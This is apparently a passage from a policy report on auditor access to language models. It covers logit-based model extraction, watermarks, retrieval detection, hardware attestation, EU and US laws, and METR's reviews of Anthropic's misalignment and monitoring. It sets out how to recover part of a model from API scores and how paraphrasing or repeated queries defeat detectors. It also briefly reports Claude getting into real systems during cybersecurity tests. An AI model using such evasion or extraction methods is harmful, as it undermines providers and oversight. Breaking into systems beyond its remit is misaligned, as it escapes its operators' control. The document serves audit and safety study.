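The *Glimpse* results also show why a high score from one model doesn't identify that model as the source. GPT-4's probabilities separated human text from Claude 3 Opus's text with an AUROC of 0.982, from ChatGPT's with 0.974, and from GPT-4's own with 0.965. An auditor who treated a high GPT-4 score as proof that GPT-4 wrote the text would often accuse the wrong provider.

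Exact scores are more useful for ruling a model out. If the model gives a passage an extremely low probability under every plausible prompt, it probably didn't write that passage as it stands, though someone could have edited the model's reply.

### What the probabilities give away

Providers have a good reason to be careful with log probabilities, because they can reveal part of the model itself. In its last step, a language model turns an internal list of d numbers, h, into a score for each of the V tokens in its vocabulary:

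scores = W · h

W is a fixed matrix with V rows and d columns, where d is the model's internal width. Every list of scores is therefore a weighted sum of the same d columns, whatever the prompt. If d were 2, the scores for any third prompt would usually be a weighted sum of the scores for the first two. An outsider who collects enough complete lists can find d by counting how many are linearly independent.

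APIs return scores for only the top few tokens, but some also let users raise the scores of chosen tokens. An attacker can reconstruct the full list of scores by boosting a few tokens at a time into the top few and then subtracting the boost. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used this approach in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) to recover the final matrix of two small OpenAI models, up to a symmetry, for less than $20. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its final matrix would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response.

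The attack recovers only one layer of the model. But log probabilities also help competitors distill the model, since a student model learns more from a distribution over many tokens than from one sampled token. Exact scores for submitted text would also help someone test whether a model had been trained on private records, or adjust a machine-written essay until it passed a detector.

*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) shows that the set of lists of token scores a model can produce works as a signature. With enough access to the scores, an auditor could use this signature to recognise a model or detect an unannounced update.

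A provider could reduce the risk by giving scoring access only to approved auditors, limiting their queries and disabling the option to boost tokens. It could also return one total per text instead of separate values for every token. The total would be enough for a likelihood comparison, but Fast-DetectGPT would also need the expected value and variance.

### Fixed versions and disclosed prompts

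A pinned version is a model that the provider promises to keep unchanged under a dated name. It gives the auditor a stable reference for checking resellers and lets other auditors repeat the tests. It also prevents an unannounced update from invalidating a fitted surrogate during an investigation.

These references don't last long. OpenAI plans to shut down the August 2025 version of GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, after about 16 months. Its policy promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, although GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 received three months. Developers can sometimes pay for dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown. An auditor who expects a dispute should collect her reference replies early, since a court or regulator may ask about the model after it is shut down.

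The promise is hard to check from outside. OpenAI's completions interface returns a code called a system fingerprint, which is meant to show when the server configuration has changed. A change in the code could help explain a sudden difference in replies, but OpenAI generates the code, so an auditor who doubts OpenAI can't treat it as independent evidence.

Disclosing the system prompt would remove another common source of doubt. In Parikh's audit of OpenRouter, 19 of the 95 endpoints with a comparable host billed more input tokens than other hosts of the same model, and 15 of those 19 still matched the model they advertised. If those hosts published their system prompts, an auditor could give her own copy of the model the same prompt and see whether the difference disappeared.

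If a provider published the prompt it adds to requests, an auditor could partly check that disclosure against the number of tokens billed. A published prompt of 50 tokens, for example, could not account for the more than 1,200 extra tokens that Parikh found with Grok 4.7. A matching count would be weaker evidence than a mismatch, because providers can add text without billing for it.

To pin versions, a provider has to keep old models on expensive hardware. Publishing a prompt may expose product details to competitors and help people circumvent the model's instructions. The provider could limit both problems by keeping only a few versions available to auditors and showing them the prompts in confidence.

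### Searching the provider's logs

A provider could check whether its model wrote a text by searching the model's past replies, instead of estimating whether the model could have written it. Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) proposed this in *Paraphrasing Evades Detectors of AI-Generated Text, but Retrieval Is an Effective Defense*. The provider stores the replies in a searchable database. When an auditor submits a text, the system finds the stored reply closest to it in meaning or wording and reports a match if the similarity exceeds a threshold.

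Searching by meaning makes the method resistant to rewording. Krishna and colleagues built DIPPER, the paraphrasing program that *Glimpse* later used in its tests. At a 1% false positive rate, DIPPER cut DetectGPT's detection rate from 70.3% to 4.6%, but searching a database of 15 million replies from one model still found 80% to 97% of the paraphrased texts.

Of the methods here, only a log search could also recover the prompt, time and account behind a found text. For a long, distinctive passage, it would settle attribution far more convincingly than any surrogate.

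A frontier provider's log would be much larger than 15 million replies, so searching it would produce more accidental matches. If two unrelated texts matched once in ten billion comparisons, a search of a billion replies would return a false match for about one text in ten. The provider would have to set a stricter threshold, which would miss more paraphrases. Short and formulaic texts would be especially difficult.

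Even a correct match in the provider's log doesn't prove that the model wrote the text. If a student pastes her own essay into a chatbot and asks it to fix the commas, the log will contain a nearly identical essay as the model's reply. The auditor needs to see the prompt to tell her essay apart from one the model wrote.

A failed search of a provider's stored replies proves little, because the text may come from another provider or from an open-weight model on somebody's own computer. Providers also don't keep every reply. OpenAI, for example, offers some organisations zero data retention.

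Storage is probably a minor cost. If a provider handled a billion replies a day and stored a searchable 1,000-byte summary of each, the archive would grow by about a terabyte a day. Privacy is a more serious problem because people discuss their health, work and relationships with chatbots, and a searchable archive would be a tempting target for hackers and governments.

Limiting the answer to yes or no doesn't fully protect users. An employer could submit an anonymous complaint and learn whether someone had drafted it with the model. The provider would need to decide who may search and for what purpose, and who reviews the searches. The auditor would also have to show the provider the text she is investigating.

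### Watermark detectors

A provider can watermark its model's replies with a secret "green" list, much as an author can watermark her own writing. In the scheme that Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) describe in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, a secret key and the preceding token determine the list at each position. A detector with the key counts the green tokens and computes

z = (G − γT) / √(T · γ · (1 − γ))

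where T is the number of tokens, G is the number that are green, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list.

Suppose γ is one half and a 200-token text contains 130 green tokens. Without a watermark, we would expect 100, with a standard deviation of 7.1, so z is 4.2. The chance of a count at least this high is about one in 90,000 if the tokens behave like independent draws. Repeated phrases break that assumption, so a well-designed detector counts each repeated combination only once.

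The calculation doesn't require the prompt or a model of human writing. Because the provider chooses the key at random, a person's predictable style should not make her words green more often. This avoids the main weakness of likelihood detectors and could give an auditor a reliable false positive rate even for a single essay.

Rewriting weakens the signal. If a paraphrase preserves only two-fifths of the watermark's extra green tokens, the example has 112 green tokens and a z-score of 1.7, which unmarked text would exceed about 4% of the time. Krishna and colleagues found that paraphrasing with DIPPER could evade watermark detection. Predictable text is also hard to mark, because the model can't favour green tokens much when only one continuation makes sense.

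A positive watermark test shows that the text carries a provider's mark, but it may not show which model version wrote the text unless the provider uses a separate key for each version. A student model trained on watermarked replies might inherit some of the signal, which would be useful evidence of distillation but could make attribution harder. A negative result doesn't rule out machine writing, since other providers use different keys or none, and anyone running an open-weight model can switch the watermark off.

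Watermarking can have little effect on writing quality. *Scalable Watermarking for Identifying Large Language Model Outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) tested Google's SynthID-Text on nearly 20 million Gemini replies and found no meaningful difference between users' ratings of watermarked and unwatermarked text. Controlling access to the detector is harder. If anyone can query it without limit, people can keep editing a text until the watermark disappears, or try to forge the watermark on text the model never wrote. Restricting the detector to approved auditors reduces these risks but leaves everyone else without a way to check.

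### Signed replies and hardware attestation

A digital signature can show that a reply came from a particular provider and that nobody altered it. The provider signs the prompt, reply, time and model name with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If resellers had to pass these signatures on to customers, they could no longer present Qwen's replies as GPT-5's.

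Hardware attestation lets an auditor check that the provider put the right model name on a reply, which a signature cannot prove. When the server loads the model, a protected processor computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights or software. The processor signs the hash with a key that its manufacturer installed, and the auditor compares the hash with that of the approved version, without seeing the weights.

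*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* proposes running models in protected hardware. Attestation from this hardware could have settled the dispute over the Llama 4 Maverick endpoint in Parikh's audit without statistics. It could also reveal whether a developer had replaced its own model for every customer.

The hash only identifies the model. Auditors can know how that model behaves only if somebody has tested the version with the same hash. The attestation also has to cover the system prompt and any software that routes requests to other models, or the provider could change the replies outside the protected part. Auditors must trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that nobody has broken the chip's protections.

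Providers would have to adapt large serving systems to protected hardware and publish a new hash with every software update, including harmless ones. Neither signatures nor attestation would help with most found texts, because people usually copy the text without the signature.

The table matches each kind of access to the audit task it would help most.

| Access | Task it would help most | Remaining doubt |
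|---|---|---|
| Top-k log probabilities | Verifying an open-weight model on another company's servers | Harmless hardware differences; no trusted reference for a proprietary model |
| Scores for submitted text | Detecting machine text; cheaper membership tests | Unknown prompt, similar models, and no score from a model trained without the text |
| Pinned version and disclosed system prompt | Checking resellers and repeating an audit | Whether the provider kept its promise and disclosed everything |
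| Search of logged replies | Attributing a long found text to a provider | Missing logs, accidental matches, and human text that the model only corrected |
| Watermark detector | Detecting and attributing text from a participating provider | Rewriting, short or predictable text, and unmarked models |
| Signed replies | Confirming that a reseller passed on a provider's reply unchanged | Whether the provider named the right model |
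| Hardware attestation | Verifying which weights and software produced a reply | How that model behaves, and what happens outside the protected hardware |

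## What laws, codes and company practice give outside auditors

Providers could give auditors log probabilities, searchable logs, fixed model versions and detectors, but few rules require them to. As of December 2026, public authorities have some power to inspect frontier models, but independent auditors have almost none. Independent auditors mostly rely on access that any customer can buy or that a company has agreed to give them.

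### The dispute over text-only audits

Casper and colleagues argue that text-only access can't support a rigorous audit. An auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, so she will miss rare failures. If one prompt in a million produced a harmful reply, 10,000 random prompts would have a 1% chance of including one, and she would need about three million for a 95% chance. With access to the model's weights, she could compute how each change to a prompt would affect the reply and use that to search for failures. She could also train the model a little further to see whether abilities the developer had suppressed came back.

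Text-only access also hides which part of a system was responsible for the final text, since an endpoint may combine a model with filters on its inputs and outputs. A developer who knows the test questions can correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Casper and colleagues add that a weak audit can do harm by giving the public false confidence, and that today's voluntary practice may become the legal standard. They note that in 2021 Google told EU lawmakers there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs.

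Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should have at least text-only access. Replies from the trained model show how the deployed model behaves, whereas developers could build many different models from the same training data, training procedure, or architecture without its weights. Text-only tests also protect trade secrets, still work when the developer changes the architecture, and let the auditor try situations that have not yet arisen. But Cen and Alur don't think such tests are always enough, because replies can't reveal what the developer intended or whether it followed good practice, and some audits also need log probabilities.

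The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they address different kinds of audit. Cen and Alur's main example is a New York City law on hiring software, under which an auditor estimates how often the software selects people from different groups. A sample is good for estimating such rates. Casper and colleagues worry about rare failures, which a sample will probably miss.

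Two papers disagree about how far to trust text-only audits. Cen and Alur write that the results of such an audit are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice, although they also list manipulation as an open problem. That guarantee fails if the provider can recognise the auditor's account or questions. In simulations by Goyal, Cen and Ho, access beyond text was decisive in catching a developer who reported a response to a different input.

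Auditors who use surrogates will find text-only access most useful for checking resellers and fitting surrogates, and less useful for tracing a found text. Cen and Alur's argument against relying on training data doesn't apply to membership inference, where the question is whether a text was in that data. A searchable copy of the training data would answer most of the questions that text-only membership tests leave open. Casper and colleagues say that auditors may also need the data to judge whether a developer complied with copyright law.

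### Security and the burden of proof

Developers fear that auditors will leak their weights or methods. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can analyse a model thoroughly without taking a copy away. Auditors could run their analyses on the developer's servers through a research interface, or write tests on a mock model and submit them to run on the real one. For fuller access, they could work in a secure room at the company, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends its more than 300 inspectors to nuclear sites. Contracts and conflict-of-interest rules could add protection, as they already do in financial auditing.

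They concede that it's hard to decide what is safe to share. Sharing a small subset of the weights may be harmless, but sharing the products of weights and internal activations might let someone reconstruct the model. They therefore want a procedure that lets developers object to particular requests and has someone rule on the objections.

Attackers target evaluators. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reported that attackers stole one of its API keys in March 2026 and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its public systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, and the stolen key worked only for public models. A key to a private scoring interface would have been more useful to them, which is a reason to keep access to such interfaces on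 the developer's premises or behind strict query limits.

Cen and Alur decide when an auditor needs more than a model's replies by asking who bears the burden of proof. If the law presumes that a provider complies, the auditor must find enough evidence to overturn that presumption, and the provider gains nothing by disclosing more. If the law presumes that the provider does not comply, the provider has a reason to open its records.

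In the KBF audit of resellers, for example, one reseller's Claude endpoint disagreed with the official answers slightly more often than normal, but not by enough for Fang and colleagues to flag it. That reseller passes if auditors presume compliance, but if they presume non-compliance, it fails until it produces better evidence, such as replies signed by Anthropic, if Anthropic offered them.

The choice of presumption also determines what a "statistically significant" audit means. Rules under the New York City law require enough data for significance but don't specify the hypothesis. Finding no significant bias doesn't show that the software is fair, because the sample may have been too small. Repeated testing also makes a false positive more likely. If an auditor tests an honest endpoint every month, with independent tests and a 1% false positive rate, she has an 11% chance of wrongly flagging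 it at least once in a year.

### European Union

From 2 August 2026, Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model when the provider's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". That wording is broad enough to cover log probabilities or the scoring of a submitted text, though the article mentions neither. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

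The Commission may appoint independent experts to do this work, but they act on its behalf and it decides what they examine. A university investigating a suspicious essay, or a publisher that suspects a developer of copying its books, has no such right of access.

The safety chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, covers models with systemic risk. It commits signatories to use qualified independent evaluators, except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find a suitable evaluator. It also provides for outside evaluators to have free access after release, including to a model's visible reasoning. Logits, the raw scores behind a model's output probabilities, are among the things it lists that an evaluation team may need. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused. Signatories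 choose the evaluators, who assess systemic risk. An auditor who wants to know which model wrote a smear campaign would have to persuade the company that her question concerns that risk.

Article 50 of the Act separately requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as artificial, as far as technically feasible. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date, and the Commission later proposed more time for systems already on the market. The duty doesn't cover systems that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially change what the user supplied, so it excludes many of the lightly edited texts that are also hardest for detectors and frontier judges to classify.

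A mark is of little use to an auditor who can't read it. The Commission's December 2025 draft of a code on marking would have had providers offer a free detector or a checking interface. A second draft, in March 2026, made logging outputs optional for providers. Auditors should rely only on the final text, because the drafts changed in ways that matter to them.

The Act also helps a little with questions about training data. Providers must publish a summary of what they trained on, and the Commission's template includes a list of the most heavily scraped web domains. A publisher might find her site on that list but not learn which articles the developer used.

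The EU's Digital Services Act gives independent auditors a firmer role. According to Cen and Alur's survey of audit laws, the Act provides for annual independent audits of very large online platforms and search engines and gives researchers special access to data. Those audits test whether a platform complies with the Act and don't identify the source of a text.

### United States

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report how far outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. These provisions do not entitle auditors to test anything,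 though an earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a reply to a critic in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company argued for a stronger law than the one that passed.

Another California law, the AI Transparency Act, goes further on detectors. From August 2026, it requires large providers to offer the public a free tool that checks whether their system made or altered an image, video or sound recording. The requirement doesn't cover text, the subject of all the experiments described here.

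New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. The law requires developers to give information to that office but not to independent auditors.

A federal executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that it works like a licensing system in practice, since the Commerce Department used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw two models. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework,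 according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether government testers see probabilities or logs.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence promised to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. The pledge doesn't give any particular auditor a right to access.

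Congress is considering three major proposals, none of which is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, while the MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, although most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Anthropic has also circulated a draft, which Mowshowitz describes as a variation on the FRONTIER Act that would override significant parts of state law. Transformer says the three bills would not override stronger state rules.

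| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who gets access or information | Probabilities, logs or detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | In force | The Commission and experts it appoints | Names none of them, but allows any appropriate technical means |
| EU General-Purpose AI Code | Voluntary | Evaluators the company selects | Raw scores where an evaluation needs them |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Starting date of August 2026, with more time proposed for older systems | Anyone who can read the marks | Marks on text and other media; a draft code added a free detector |
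| California SB 53 | In force | The public and state officials, through reports | None |
| California AI Transparency Act | Starting date of August 2026 | Anyone | A free detector, but not for text |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts in January 2027 | The public and state officials, through reports | None |
| US pre-release framework | Voluntary | The federal government | Undisclosed |
| Bills in Congress | Not law | Government evaluators | None among the provisions Transformer describes |

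### What access changed in METR's reviews

Companies can give auditors more than the law requires, as Anthropic did with METR. In August 2026, Anthropic published a report concluding that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (harmful aims that training failed to prevent). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked that conclusion for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the report's internal version, which contains material omitted from the public one.

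Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, but did not overturn the overall verdict. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but the reviewers report that it made no redactions and that they changed no conclusions.

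METR had much deeper access for its next review. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing and staff. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models.

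Anthropic's public report said that AI had sped up the company's own research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version was less certain. The private version's central estimate was just under 2, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, though it also called a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

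METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could describe the redactions in general terms and listed the important evidence it was unable to discuss. These disclosures help, but outsiders cannot repeat the analysis and have to take much of it on trust. By contrast, anyone with a copy of Falcon-7B can rerun Binoculars.

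After seeing non-public material for Anthropic's earlier risk report, from February, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk (*Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026). In the spring, METR also ran a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, published as *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR wrote in a later progress report (2026) that the depth of its access let it put a limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed.

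Preparing records for an outsider can also help a company find incidents it missed. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which Claude got into real systems, and found three. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that staff assembling transcripts for METR in August noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

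None of these reviews used a surrogate or tried to trace a text to its source. They are evidence that outside-the-box access, such as internal documents and interviews, is useful. The October reviewers learned a good deal without running the model. The reviews don't show what log probabilities or weights would have added.

### Policy options and the objections to them

The easiest reform would be to state the auditor's access beside every finding. Casper and colleagues call for this because readers cannot interpret an audit without knowing what the auditor could see. METR (2026) already does it in its summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.1. The summary lists scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview, and ten business days of API access with the model's reasoning visible. It also discloses that Anthropic could review and edit the text.

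A surrogate-based finding would need different details. An auditor might write: "Binoculars, with an unfitted Qwen pair, scored a 200-word found text. The prompt and source were unknown. On similar texts, this method detected 26% of machine writing at a 1% false positive rate." Few people would expel a student after reading that the test was so weak. For attribution, the auditor would add the candidate models and their version dates.

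One objection is that such details help people evade detection. They could also give a provider an easy way to dismiss an audit that it had weakened by refusing access. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) gives the example of ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, software that predicts reoffending. The software's maker and some academics disputed the statistics, and the paper attributes such disputes largely to poor access. An audit statement should therefore also record what the auditor requested and the provider refused. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. A label that covers only access could therefore make a poor audit look good.

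Lawmakers could also turn Cen and Alur's minimum into a right to query a deployed model, including a version that stays fixed throughout an investigation. This would help auditors check resellers and let them refit surrogates after each release. Casper and colleagues object that a legal minimum tends to become a maximum. A provider could also treat registered auditors better than ordinary customers, so auditors would need to send some queries from anonymous accounts.

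Approved auditors could also get log probabilities and scores for submitted text. The security objection is serious because such scores can expose part of a model and help competitors copy it. Exact scores would help with detection and make membership tests easier to run, but they wouldn't establish who wrote a text of unknown origin or whether a developer trained on a disputed book. A rule granting access only for tasks where exact scores have a proven benefit would be easier to defend than a general right to them.

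For attribution, searching the provider's logs would be more useful than surrogate-model scores, but privacy is the main obstacle. Providers might compromise by offering anonymised records or records with some data removed. Zaccour and colleagues tested such measures in a much simpler audit, which estimated gaps between groups in predictions of reoffending and healthcare coverage. They found that minimising and anonymising individual records could greatly increase the auditor's errors. Removing prompts from a log would be just as damaging, because prompts show whether the model wrote an essay or only corrected it. A court or regulator could instead authorise the search for one text at a time and let the auditor see only the matching record. That would protect most users but be too slow for checking thousands of posts.

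Shifting the burden of proof to providers would pressure them without prescribing what they must share. A reseller that had to prove which model it served would have a reason to demand signed replies from the developer. The rule would be harsher on an honest developer accused of training on a book, because no membership test can show that a text was absent. The developer could clear itself only by opening its training data, and small companies might not have kept adequate records. Lawmakers could limit the rule to facts that a provider can reasonably document.

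The most ambitious proposal is to put evaluators inside the companies permanently. Anthropic has begun to do this voluntarily with six METR researchers, who have company laptops and office space. Anthropic compares them to the examiners that regulators place in large banks. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes the terms. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

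Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison with banking. He argues that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't withdraw. Some of its employees also have strong social ties to people at AI companies, which would disqualify an accountant from auditing a client. METR's critical findings show that its reviewers are willing to disagree with Anthropic, but that willingness doesn't give METR the authority Gyges says it lacks.

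Government evaluators like those in the SAFE AI Act draft would have a legal right to stay. But they might share less with the public, judging by the secrecy around the current testing framework. An act creating them could require them to publish their findings, describe every redaction, and let a second group of evaluators repeat the work on the same records. Developers would object that every additional reader increases the risk of a leak.
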